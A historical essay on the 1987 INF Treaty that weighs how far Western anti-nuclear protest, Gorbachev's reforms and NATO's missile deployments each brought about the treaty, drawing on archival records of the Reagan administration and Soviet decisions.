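# Gorbachev, Western protest and the INF Treaty: did the movement succeed only once the adversary changed?

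## The missiles, the protests and the rival explanations

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987. It was the first nuclear agreement between the two countries to abolish an entire category of weapon rather than limit growth. It settled a dispute over missiles in Europe that had run since the late 1970s. In the early 1980s millions of people in Western Europe and the United States protested against the missiles but failed to prevent their deployment. After 1985 a new leadership in Moscow dropped one negotiating position after another until few obstacles to a treaty remained. Historians still disagree about how much credit the protesters,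 Gorbachev, and the Western governments that deployed their missiles despite the protests each deserve.

### The missiles and the double-track decision

Western Europe had been within range of Soviet nuclear missiles since around 1960. The early types, the SS-4 and SS-5, carried one warhead each, were inaccurate and had to be loaded with liquid fuel before launch, so NATO could hope to spot the preparations and destroy the missiles on the ground. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to replace them with the SS-20, which used solid fuel, travelled on a mobile launcher and carried three accurate warheads. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, put its range at 5,000 kilometres. SALT II, the superpowers' 1979 agreement on strategic weapons, did not limit the SS-20 because it counted a missile as intercontinental only if its range exceeded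 5,500 kilometres. The SS-20 could hit most West European capitals from deep inside the Soviet Union but could not reach the American mainland.

That last fact caused much of the alarm. NATO's doctrine of flexible response was to meet an attack at a matching level and threaten to escalate from there. The alliance had no land-based missile in Europe to match the SS-20, so an American president answering an SS-20 strike might have had to use intercontinental weapons and invite a Soviet strike on American cities. European leaders feared that he would hold back, a danger they called "decoupling". The question was usually whether the United States would risk New York for Bonn or Paris (Anderson and Nelson, *The INF Treaty*, 2019). The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, raised the problem in a London speech in October 1977.

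American commanders were less worried. They already had thousands of short-range and air-delivered nuclear weapons in Europe and 400 submarine-launched missiles set aside for a European war. One Pentagon official quoted by Anderson and Nelson could not recall any discussion of what the new missiles would be aimed at, beyond Soviet territory in general. The missiles were meant to reassure allies and show that the alliance held together. Protest in the host countries seriously threatened that purpose, because the missiles would do very little to prove European resolve if Europeans refused to have them.

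The United States offered two weapons. The Pershing II was a ballistic missile for West Germany only. The ground-launched cruise missile was a naval Tomahawk mounted on a vehicle. It was slower than the Pershing II but had a longer range, and it was very accurate and hard to detect in flight. West Germany did not want to be the only host, and the cruise missiles meant that Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands could host missiles too.

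Moscow feared the Pershing II most, and the two sides disputed its range and flight time. American officials gave its range as 1,800 kilometres, which put Moscow at or just beyond the limit of its reach from West Germany. Soviet officials said 2,400, which put the capital well within range. Soviet officials and Western peace groups gave the flight time as five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts said 15 to 20. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, attribute most of this gap to the time Soviet-bloc reconnaissance needed to confirm a launch, about ten minutes. Subtracting that from NATO's figure leaves five to ten minutes, close to the Soviet estimate. By either estimate, Soviet leaders would have had almost no time to decide on a response, and they worried that a surprise attack could kill them before they gave any order. No Soviet missile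 of this class posed the same threat to Washington.

NATO's ministers adopted the plan, known as the double-track decision, in Brussels on 12 December 1979. Their communiqué (NATO, 1979) committed the alliance to deploying 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 cruise missiles, each with a single warhead, and proposed talks with Moscow to limit such weapons on both sides. The two tracks depended on each other, because the ministers described the commitment to deploy as the foundation for serious negotiations, and results in the talks could reduce the number of missiles NATO needed. Deployment would begin only at the end of 1983, which left four years for diplomacy and for opponents to organise.

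In April 1980 British activists, among them the historian E. P. Thompson, launched an appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament at the House of Commons, and the wider movement called for a nuclear-free zone from Poland to Portugal. The campaign made demands of both blocs, and one of its first pamphlets was titled *No Cruise Missiles, No SS20s*. In the United States the nuclear freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. These movements became some of the largest in the post-war West. The first American missiles still arrived on schedule in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks.

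### What the treaty did, and how it ended

Four years later the two governments agreed to give up the missiles altogether. Reagan had offered something close to this in November 1981 with his zero option, under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. The final treaty went further and took in shorter-range missiles too. The treaty text, which the Reagan Library (1987) reproduces, allowed three years for destroying the intermediate-range missiles and 18 months for the shorter-range ones. Gassert and colleagues give the totals by type:

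| | Intermediate-range (over 1,000 and up to 5,500 km) | Shorter-range (500 to 1,000 km) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 234 Pershing II, 443 cruise missiles | 169 Pershing IA | 846 |
| Soviet Union | 654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 SSC-X-4 cruise missiles | 718 SS-12, 239 SS-23 | 1,846 |

The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The imbalance in warheads was wider, since each SS-20 carried three. Yet the 2,692 missiles the two sides gave up made up only 3 or 4 per cent of the world's nuclear arsenals. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, or British and French weapons. Each side could also keep the nuclear warheads from the missiles it destroyed.

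The INF Treaty's inspections had no precedent. The two sides exchanged lists of every missile and site, which inspectors then checked on the ground. Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. They could make short-notice visits for ten years after the three-year elimination period. At Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had built the SS-20, American inspectors monitored the factory gates continuously because the plant also made an intercontinental missile whose first stage looked like the SS-20's. Soviet inspectors had a similar post at the former Pershing plant in Utah. This monitoring could last up to 13 years, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty [INF Treaty]*.

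The treaty held for three decades. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it with a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, which Russia denied. Washington gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, 2019). Russia's foreign ministry blamed the Americans (DW, 2019), and Moscow proposed that both sides refrain from deploying such missiles. NATO governments refused on the grounds that Russia had already deployed the missiles it was promising not to deploy (Liang, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, 2025). Moscow formally dropped its moratorium in August 2025. In July 2026 Germany agreed to buy Tomahawk cruise missiles from the United States (Bulleri, *Deutschland kauft Tomahawk-Marschflugkörper in den USA*, 2026). American engineers had developed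 the ground-launched cruise missile of 1983 from the Tomahawk.

### Reciprocity and the adversary argument

Reciprocity means answering another state's concession with a concession. Russia sought this with its 2019 offer but did not get it, because the other side did not believe that Moscow was conceding anything. The INF Treaty, by contrast, followed a series of Soviet concessions that Western governments came to believe were real.

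The adversary argument is the objection that restraint at home only helps a rival who will not restrain itself. Western governments used it against the protesters throughout the early 1980s, warning that if Dutch or West German voters blocked the new missiles, the Soviet Union would have no reason to bargain away its SS-20s. The Soviet negotiators' conduct gave this some support. Bohlen and colleagues report that most analysts thought Moscow had little interest in a settlement before 1984 and was waiting for Western protest to stop the new missiles.

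The freeze campaign asked both superpowers to freeze their nuclear arsenals, but Reagan still called the proposal "a very dangerous fraud" in a March 1983 speech quoted in the Wilson Center's *Whither Pax Atomica?* Even an equal freeze in 1982 would have favoured the Soviet Union, because it would have kept out every Pershing II while leaving the SS-20s already deployed in place. The movements could threaten a West German or British government with electoral defeat, but they had no such power over the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee. When European activists looked for independent partners in Moscow, they found the Group for Establishing Trust, which formed in June 1982 with eleven members and whose activists faced harassment and imprisonment.

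The adversary argument rests on the assumption that the rival's behaviour is fixed, or at least that restraint will not change it. If Soviet leaders were arming partly out of fear, Western restraint might have led them to show restraint too. Nobody in the West could tell from Soviet missiles in 1982 whether fear was a motive, because a frightened government and an aggressive one might both have built the SS-20.

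### Four explanations and what each predicts

Any account of the treaty has to explain why Moscow accepted in 1987 roughly what it had rejected in 1981. According to the Soviet-reform explanation, Moscow had a new leader, Gorbachev, who wanted calm abroad and lower military spending so that he could repair the economy, and who had come to think that neither side could make itself safe by arming against the other. The movement explanation is that protest strongly influenced both sides, by making confrontation harder for Reagan and his allies and by giving Gorbachev ideas and a Western public ready to welcome his offers. The strength explanation is that the deployments of 1983 ended Moscow's hope of getting what it wanted without concessions. Anderson and Nelson take a similar view, calling the treaty a triumph of American and NATO deterrence and diplomacy. According to the conditional explanation,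 protest had real effects but could produce a treaty only in combination with a change in the adversary.

These accounts lead to different expectations about the evidence.

| Explanation | When policy should move | Who should move first | What leaders' private records should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet reform | After Gorbachev took office in March 1985, whatever the state of Western protest | Moscow, sometimes with nothing in return | Soviet leaders discussing the economy and a new idea of security, with Western pressure in the background |
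| Movement | While protest was strong or soon after, so from about 1981 | Western governments under pressure at home, or Moscow in response to activists | Leaders on both sides giving protest as a reason for particular decisions |
| Strength | After the missiles arrived in November 1983, under any Soviet leader | Moscow, while NATO held its position | Soviet alarm about the Pershing II and the cost of competing |
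| Conditional | Little before 1985, then quickly, on terms that protest had already made popular | Moscow, with Western governments under public pressure to respond | Soviet leaders with motives of their own, and Western leaders accepting offers partly because voters wanted them to |

The explanations overlap in what they predict. Under three of the four, Moscow would make the first large concessions, so finding that it did would count mainly against the simplest form of the movement explanation. Gorbachev took office only sixteen months after the missiles arrived, which makes it hard to tell the strength and Soviet-reform explanations apart by dates alone. Much therefore depends on the private records, which can also be ambiguous. In October 1986 Gorbachev told colleagues preparing for a summit that the Pershing II was like a gun pressed to the Soviet temple. That fits the strength explanation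 well, but one would also expect the remark if the change of leader was decisive, since his predecessors had faced the same missiles and walked out of the talks.

### "No effect" and "not alone"

The failure to stop the missiles in 1983 is good evidence that protest, at least on the scale it reached, could not have brought about a treaty without a change in the Soviet leadership. That claim is easily confused with the claim that protest had no effect, which means that the same treaty would have been signed at about the same time without the marches. The failure in 1983 is poor evidence that protest had no effect, because a cause can be too weak to produce a result by itself and still be necessary for it or change its terms.

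Bohlen and colleagues conclude that the protests had little effect on the course of the negotiations. Yet they also report that supporters of the zero option in Washington put winning over Western publics ahead of finding terms that Moscow might accept, and that European governments agreed to the wider ban of 1987 partly to avoid another domestic fight over missiles. On their evidence, public opposition helped shape both the opening offer and the final terms, even if it had little effect on the talks in between.

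Nobody can cleanly test the "no effect" claim, because we cannot observe a Gorbachev who came to power without five years of Western protest before him. The conditional explanation treats the change in Moscow as luck that the movements could use but not cause. But if Western activists helped form the ideas that Gorbachev brought into office, then protest helped create the condition for its own success.

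The question has returned because of artificial intelligence. Critics of AI pause campaigns, which want governments to halt or slow the development of the most advanced AI systems, make the adversary argument about China instead of the Soviet Union. They say that if American companies stop, Chinese ones will carry on. If the conditional explanation is right about 1987 and the comparison holds, the campaigns' influence may depend on signs of Chinese restraint that they cannot produce themselves.

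## 1979 to 1984: the largest protests and no treaty

Between the double-track decision of 1979 and Gorbachev's arrival in 1985, the protesters faced a Soviet leadership that had not begun to reform. Three ailing men, Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, led the country in turn, and none agreed to give up the SS-20. The protests had more effect in Washington, where they influenced what Reagan offered Moscow, how he spoke about nuclear war and which weapons Congress would fund.

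### The marches and the freeze votes

The first large wave of marches came in the autumn of 1981. Cary (2019), in *Helmut Schmidt, Euromissiles, and the Peace Movement*, puts the October crowds at 250,000 in Bonn, about as many in London, and 200,000 each in Brussels and Rome. Up to 400,000 people marched in Amsterdam the next month. Two years later, just before the missiles were due, the crowds were larger. Half a million people marched in Rome and more than a million protested across West Germany, where 200,000 of them formed a 108-kilometre human chain from Neu-Ulm to Stuttgart. The historian Lawrence Wittner, whom the Wilson Center cites, estimates that five million people worldwide joined disarmament demonstrations in October 1983.

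The biggest American march drew as many as a million people to New York on 12 June 1982. The freeze campaign also put its demand to a vote, which the European movements could not do. In the autumn of 1982 voters in ten states considered freeze proposals, and all but Arizona's approved them. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982, then passed an amended one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The Senate blocked it in October by 58 to 40. The resolution would not have bound Reagan even if it had succeeded. Later in May 1983, the same House that had passed it voted to release money for the MX, a new intercontinental missile.

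European public opinion was also hard to interpret. Polls found stable majorities against deployment in all five countries that were to host the missiles. Yet in 1980 and 1984 between 68 and 92 per cent of people in those countries also called NATO membership essential, and they kept electing governments that backed deployment. In the West German election of March 1983, the parties in favour of the missiles won 56 per cent of the vote. The Social Democrats, who had turned against the missiles after Schmidt's fall, won 38 per cent, and the new Green party won 6. Cary grants that nobody fought these elections on missiles alone, but the results suggest that many people who disliked the missiles cared more about other things, so governments could defy the protesters and stay in office. Nobody in Washington could be sure of that in 1981 or 1982, when Reagan's officials made most of the decisions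 that protest influenced.

### Where the zero option came from

Reagan announced the zero option on 18 November 1981, a few weeks after the first large marches. He later wrote that it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", and he counted the demonstrations among those realities. Secretary of State Alexander Haig, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who devised the proposal, also connected it with anti-nuclear feeling. Wittner collected these accounts in an article for the Boston Review, drawing partly on his own interviews.

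Reagan administration officials disagreed about whether they had meant the zero option to succeed. Thomas Graham, then a senior official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that the administration made the offer to ensure that the talks failed and deployment went ahead. Perle remembered struggling to persuade Weinberger, who wanted the missiles in Europe and was afraid that Moscow would accept. But on 13 October 1981, in a remark that Cary quotes, Weinberger argued that if the Soviet Union rejected the zero option after a good try, the Europeans would have no alternative to the new missiles. Perhaps he feared at first that Moscow would accept, then supported the offer once he saw how useful a rejection would be. Moscow was likely to reject it, since the Soviet missiles were already in place and the United States had not yet built its own.

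Richard Burt, an assistant secretary of state, gave the protesters the most direct credit. On the night of the announcement, he told Mary Kaldor, a leader of European Nuclear Disarmament, that the idea came from her movement's banners, which read "No Cruise, No Pershing, No SS-20". He chuckled as he said it, and a joke to an opponent is weak evidence of how the Pentagon drafted the proposal.

A better-documented route ran through European governments. By September 1979 a version of the zero option was circulating among West German officials, who passed it on to NATO and the Americans. The West German and Dutch governments then asked for the double-track decision to mention it explicitly, hoping to calm anti-nuclear feeling at home. President Jimmy Carter's administration refused because it feared that unrealistic hopes of arms control would delay the missiles. The idea was therefore older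 than Kaldor's organisation, but fear of protest was behind it from the start, and the marches of 1981 gave Reagan a reason to adopt what Carter had turned down.

### The counter-campaign and the MX

The administration also tried to argue publicly against the movement. Robert McFarlane, who later became Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House saw the freeze as a threat to funding for new nuclear weapons and to Reagan's re-election in 1984. From the spring of 1982 he chaired a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies, and sent them round the country to make the government's case. Each official and each deputy had to make at least four appearances within thirty days. In every city they had to speak at a college, to a civic group, on drive-time radio and on another talk show. The effort lasted about a year. Reagan went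 further in November 1982, when he charged that Soviet agents had instigated the freeze movement.

Reagan's language about nuclear war softened over the same period. In April 1982 he said publicly that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told people protesting against it that he was with them. Terry Dolan, a conservative organiser, complained that summer that the peace movement had co-opted the administration. That was an exaggeration, and by March 1983 Reagan was calling the Soviet Union an evil empire. But his softer words in 1982 matter for dating any change in his policy, because they came almost two years before the speech in which some historians see such a change.

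Congress had more leverage over the administration because it controlled the money. By Wittner's figures, the administration proposed 200 MX missiles and Congress paid for 50. George Shultz, who replaced Haig as secretary of state in July 1982, blamed the political climate. Senators who voted for even the smaller number wanted a serious commitment to disarmament in return. McFarlane said the administration could not get appropriations for weapons without political support, and could not get that support without "an arms control policy worthy of the name". In May 1982 the administration moved to open talks on reducing strategic weapons, and its negotiating positions gradually became more flexible.

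Protest did not cause all of this. Congress also resisted the MX because the Pentagon repeatedly failed to find a convincing way to base it that would survive a Soviet attack. The MX was a strategic weapon, so the INF talks did not cover it. Its problems affected the talks only indirectly, by leaving the United States with fewer new land-based missiles than it wanted and so more reason to bargain. Shultz and Frank Carlucci, a later defence secretary, both told a conference at Princeton in 1993 that the trouble with the MX had pushed Washington towards arms control. Their account is a problem for the strength explanation, because it implies that a shortage of American missiles made agreement more attractive.

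### Frightened allies and the walk in the woods

Allied governments put the most direct pressure on the INF talks. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1983, described West European leaders as "scared to death" of their publics. Weinberger recalled that as the demonstrations multiplied, a growing number of defence ministers urged him to do more to reach an agreement. Some allies wanted to drop the zero option or delay the missiles. The West Germans told Shultz that they needed a real negotiation, not just a show. The Dutch government, which doubted that its parliament would approve deployment, postponed the decision until 1985.

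Oliver Barton argues in a chapter of *The INF Treaty of 1987* (edited by Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) that Britain wanted the missiles above all and regarded arms control as something it had to accept to get them. Even so, a government with those priorities needed the talks to look serious, and they could hardly look serious for long if Washington never changed its position.

Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, made the boldest attempt at compromise, as he could see how desperate the allied leaders were becoming. In July 1982, on a walk in the Jura mountains near Geneva, he and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a deal that neither government had authorised. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. The United States would cancel the Pershing II and deploy only cruise missiles, four to a launcher. The Soviet Union would keep 75 SS-20s in Europe and freeze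 the number it had in Asia. The Americans would have had 300 warheads in Europe against 225 Soviet ones, but on slow missiles, and Moscow would not have faced the Pershing II, the weapon it feared most.

Both governments rejected the formula. Perle and Weinberger led the opposition in Washington. Reagan sided with them in September because he could not see why the United States should give up its fast missiles while the Soviet Union kept its own. Kvitsinsky returned to Geneva the same month with a refusal from Moscow.

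At the end of December 1982, Shultz warned Reagan that the allies could not withstand public pressure against the missiles unless Washington also made reasonable proposals. By March 1983 he had persuaded the president to set aside the zero option for the moment and offer equal numbers of missiles above zero. Public pressure had therefore moved the American position twice in sixteen months, first to zero and then to a less demanding proposal, but Moscow rejected both.

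### Why the talks failed

The offers of these years never came close to meeting.

| Date | Offer | New American missiles in Europe | Soviet missiles | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1979 | Schmidt, to Soviet leaders | None | SS-20s, with fewer warheads in total than the missiles they replaced | Moscow did not answer |
| November 1981 | Reagan's zero option | None | None | Moscow refused |
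| July 1982 | Nitze and Kvitsinsky | 75 cruise launchers with 300 warheads | 75 SS-20s in Europe with 225 warheads | Both governments refused |
| December 1982 | Andropov | None | 162 missiles in Europe, to match the British and French | NATO refused |
| March 1983 | Reagan's interim proposal | As many warheads as the Soviet Union | As many warheads as the United States | Moscow refused |

American terms were part of the problem. Until March 1983, Washington's only official offer was one several of its own officials expected Moscow to reject, and Reagan passed over the one compromise that took account of Soviet fears about the Pershing II. NATO also refused to count British and French weapons in the balance. Moscow had told Schmidt in 1980 that it would not insist on counting them, but it later changed its mind and made the issue one of the main obstacles to agreement.

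Soviet terms were no more flexible. Moscow's proposals left it with a large force of SS-20s and NATO with no new missiles. Schmidt's approach of June 1979 is the best evidence that softer Western terms would not have been enough, because he made it before the double-track decision and Reagan's election. He suggested that NATO might do without new missiles if the Soviet Union merely kept its warhead total below the old level. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, took the idea to the Politburo, where, according to Cary, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, resisted it and the opinion of the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, was decisive. The walk in the woods is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, since Soviet leaders may have doubted that Washington would support Nitze.

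The protests probably made Moscow more stubborn, because their size made it reasonable to bet that Western publics would keep the missiles out. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, made a similar point in a paper on goals for 1984, now in the Reagan Library's *Saturday Group Notes*. He listed the nervousness of West European opinion among the things that reduced Moscow's incentive to make major concessions. Politicians made the same claim in public to discredit the marchers, but Matlock was writing for a handful of colleagues and had no such motive. If he was right, the marches pushed Washington to make better offers but also encouraged Moscow to hold out for still better ones.

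The bet failed in November 1983. The West German parliament approved deployment on the 22nd, and the first missiles arrived the next day. The Soviet delegation then left the Geneva talks. According to the historian Malcolm Byrne, whose work Cary reviews, Soviet leaders had decided on the walkout months in advance, so a last-minute American concession would probably not have kept them in the talks. The protests in Western Europe largely ended.

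The Soviet Union stayed away from negotiations throughout 1984, although the missiles were by then in place. This counts against the view that Moscow was holding back mainly in the hope that Western protest would stop the deployment, since it should then have started to bargain once that hope had failed. It also counts against the simplest version of the strength explanation, which predicts concessions after deployment whoever was in charge. The evidence is not decisive, because Andropov was dying when the missiles arrived and Chernenko, his successor from February 1984, was also ill. Moscow also had reason to wait and see whether Reagan would lose in November.

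### Reagan's speech of January 1984

On 16 January 1984, less than two months after the walkout, Reagan gave a televised address on relations with the Soviet Union (Reagan Library, 1984). He said the two countries had common interests, above all in avoiding war and reducing arms. He supported a zero option for all nuclear weapons and promised to meet Moscow halfway. He ended with an imaginary Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, who shelter from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and talk about their children and jobs instead of debating their governments.

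Gorbachev took office fourteen months later. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that, by the time of this speech, fear of nuclear war had shifted American policy from confrontation to the search for agreement. If so, Washington changed course before Moscow did, which contradicts any account in which nothing changed until Gorbachev took office.

Officials' papers from the weeks before the speech help explain its causes. On 16 November 1983 Reagan asked for a small, secret group to review policy toward the Soviet Union. It met at the State Department three days later. According to the minutes, Vice-President George Bush told the group that the public was uneasy because it believed the two governments were not communicating. Matlock wanted a credible negotiating position so that voters and allies would keep supporting the government's policy.

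Reagan heard much the same from Michael Deaver, a close aide, and McFarlane. In a memo in the Reagan Library's *President Address* file, they urged him to answer the fear that his policies were raising the risk of nuclear war. They added that many influential people in Europe thought he was too quick to use force. A colleague of Matlock's wanted the allies to know that the speech responded to their concerns, and noted that the Dutch and West German leaders had been especially insistent. The minutes do not mention the peace movement itself, which had just failed to achieve its main aim. By then, its influence came through the worries it had left among voters and allied governments.

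The officials mostly treated the approaching election as a threat to the speech's credibility. Robert Gates of the CIA warned the group that people would see any initiative in the context of election-year politics. Matlock hoped that Reagan would speak before Christmas, to separate the speech from the campaign. He later argued for cutting a reference to a possible summit, because Moscow would conclude that the president needed one to win and might make large concessions to get it. The officials were planning for a second term and expected little progress before 1985.

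Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan, told Wittner that public fear of nuclear war remained "a huge vulnerability" for the president in 1984. This electoral concern is hard to separate from the effect of protest, since the freeze campaign had done much to make nuclear war an election issue.

The war scare that Fischer emphasised has less support in the papers. From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put forces on alert, according to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, and historians still dispute how seriously its leaders feared an attack. The timing fits Fischer's argument well, since Reagan asked for the small group five days after the exercise ended. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked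 that the Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack.

But the minutes of the next morning's meeting contain nothing about Able Archer or a Soviet alert. Lawrence Eagleburger of the State Department came closest when he warned that Soviet leaders could be dangerous when in trouble and urged steps to reduce the risk of miscalculation. American intelligence agencies did not produce a formal assessment of the Soviet alarm until May 1984. Able Archer may well have added to Reagan's concern, but it did not start the policy, because the contacts with Moscow had begun earlier. Shultz reminded the group that he had started regular meetings with the Soviet ambassador that spring, and that plans for more had collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people.

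McFarlane gave the group a different reason for acting now. He said three years of work had repaired American defences, revived the economy and shored up the alliance, so the United States could deal with Moscow from a position of strength. Reagan made the same point in the speech, though a president would be expected to say so in public whatever his reasons. McFarlane probably believed it, since he was speaking at a meeting so confidential that Matlock kept the only copies of its papers. The military build-up was far from finished, and the deployment in Europe had five years to run. But NATO had passed the political test of deploying the first missiles, so Reagan could make a friendly speech without seeming to give way to the people who had tried to stop the missiles.

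Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons since long before these events. Haig recalled that in 1981 the president drafted a letter to Brezhnev about a world without them, which Haig thought naive and advised him not to send. Fischer has since made this dislike central to her account. In her chapter in the volume by Gassert and colleagues, she argues that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along, and that the arms build-up, the zero option and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the ballistic missile defence programme he announced in March 1983, all served that purpose. The editors observe that this qualifies her earlier idea of a reversal.

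Reagan's constant dislike of nuclear weapons helps explain why he used his January 1984 speech to call for their abolition, which most of his advisers opposed. It cannot explain why he spoke as he did then and not in 1982. For the timing, the papers give most support to a combination of confidence after the deployment and a wish to reassure a public and allies whom the arms race had frightened.

### Whether only the tone had changed

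Sceptics can reply that Reagan changed only his tone, and his own staff left plenty of evidence for that view. When he read an early draft, he objected that it contained nothing new or newsworthy. Deaver and McFarlane agreed but advised him to leave it that way. They wrote that the press would treat the tone as news, "even if it shouldn't be". Matlock had argued against adding any new initiative, saying Moscow would take it as proof that the whole effort was a pose.

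The policy behind the speech was already a year old. In January 1983 Reagan had signed a directive that set out an agenda of arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and bilateral relations, according to the State Department's *Focus of Research and Principles of Selection for Foreign Relations, 1981–1988*. On the evening of the speech he wrote in his diary, in an entry reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that he and his staff had written it to counter Soviet propaganda that the Americans were not sincere about peace. He offered Moscow no new terms on INF missiles.

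So the reply is right about the substance of American policy, but the tone may also have mattered. A framework paper for the breakfast meeting listed three aims to leave out of explicit policy: challenging the legitimacy of the Soviet system, seeking military superiority and forcing the system to collapse. This was partly tactical, because the same paper recommended pursuing such aims indirectly. Still, Soviet leaders feared attack, so they had reason to care how threatening the United States sounded. Deaver and McFarlane wanted them to understand that Reagan would negotiate with them as equals, whatever he thought of their system.

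West European governments welcomed the speech. Aides to the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, said that he danced for joy when he read it. The White House had also sent the text to Moscow in advance, but TASS, the official Soviet news agency, dismissed the speech as propaganda with no sign of any positive change. The Soviet leadership, still unreformed, thus offered nothing in return for Reagan's more conciliatory tone. This fits the conditional explanation but is a weak test of it. Reagan had offered only words, and Soviet leaders had heard him call their country evil ten months earlier, so we cannot infer from their response how they would have answered a real concession.

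Moscow agreed to resume negotiations before Gorbachev came to power. In September 1984, after the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, attacked Reagan for never having met a Soviet leader, the president received Gromyko at the White House. In January 1985, after Reagan's re-election, Shultz and Gromyko agreed in Geneva to open new talks on INF missiles, strategic weapons and space. Soviet officials had earlier insisted that the new American missiles be removed before INF talks could resume. Chernenko's government dropped this important condition while NATO kept the missiles in place, which is better evidence for the strength explanation than anything that happened in 1984. But it had not changed its position on the SS-20s. The talks opened on 12 March 1985, the day after Gorbachev became general secretary.

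## March 1985 to September 1986: Gorbachev's first concessions and their sources

Gorbachev made his first offer on nuclear missiles within weeks of taking office. Over the next eighteen months he paused the deployment of SS-20s, stopped nuclear testing, proposed to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 and let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. The Western movements now had a Soviet leader willing to move first, which they had lacked in 1983, but the Reagan administration still gave little in return.

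| Date | Soviet move | Response from Washington |
|---|---|---|
| April 1985 | Pause in deploying SS-20s | Refusal to pause the American missiles |
| August 1985 | Halt to nuclear tests, later extended until February 1987 | Continued testing, with an invitation to Soviet observers to visit the Nevada test site |
| January 1986 | Plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000 | A counter-offer on INF missiles and no new terms on the rest |
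| July 1986 | Entry for American seismologists to check on the test halt | Export licences for their equipment, but no halt to American tests |
| September 1986 | Acceptance at Stockholm of on-site inspection of conventional forces | The same obligation for NATO's forces in Europe |

The pause in SS-20 deployments was the weakest of these offers. Gorbachev paired it with a request that the United States stop installing its own missiles in Western Europe. Reagan replied that this would lock in a huge Soviet advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. His objection was reasonable, as it had been to a freeze in 1982. Any Soviet leader would also have had reason to look restrained in 1985, because the Dutch decision on cruise missiles was still to come. The halt to nuclear testing is better evidence of both a change in Moscow and Western influence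 on it.

### Where the test moratorium came from

Since 1963 a treaty had confined American, Soviet and British nuclear tests to underground sites. A complete halt to testing, one of the freeze campaign's three demands, would have made it much harder for either superpower to develop new warheads.

In 1984 a Washington lobby group, the Center for Defense Information, asked Reagan for a worldwide ban on nuclear tests. A State Department official refused on his behalf on 31 December, writing that the United States favoured a ban as a long-term objective but doubted that anyone could verify it. On 18 January 1985 the group wrote to Chernenko instead. It heard nothing until April, a month after his death, when the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought a reply to its office. Two days later TASS announced that Moscow had agreed to a moratorium at the Center's urging. It would begin on 6 August,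 the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, a date the group also promoted in its *Simultaneous Test Ban* (1985).

The reply did not make clear whether the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing alone. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 10 June proposing that both countries stop. On 28 July he announced a unilateral halt until 1 January 1986, or longer if the United States joined in, as Bidgood and Revill recount in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026).

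Doctors had argued for something similar. Political scientist Matthew Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) draws on a June 1984 speech by the American cardiologist Bernard Lown in its account of how the moratorium began. Lown and a Soviet cardiologist, Yevgeny Chazov, had started International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) after six doctors from the two countries met in Geneva in December 1980. By the mid-1980s it had affiliates in 40 countries and more than 145,000 members, according to the Nobel Prize's *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War*. Its influence in Moscow probably owed more to Chazov than to its size. He was known as the Kremlin's doctor, so IPPNW had a route to Soviet leaders that the marchers lacked.

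The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was the most important intermediary. In 1983 he set up a committee of Soviet scientists that exchanged visits with the Federation of American Scientists, a small arms-control group. He accompanied Gorbachev on a trip to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser soon afterwards. Frank von Hippel, the physicist who chaired the federation, recalls in an interview with Tomoko Kurokawa that he and his colleagues had never heard of Gorbachev and could only hope that their Soviet contacts had influence (Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), in *Citizen Scientist*).

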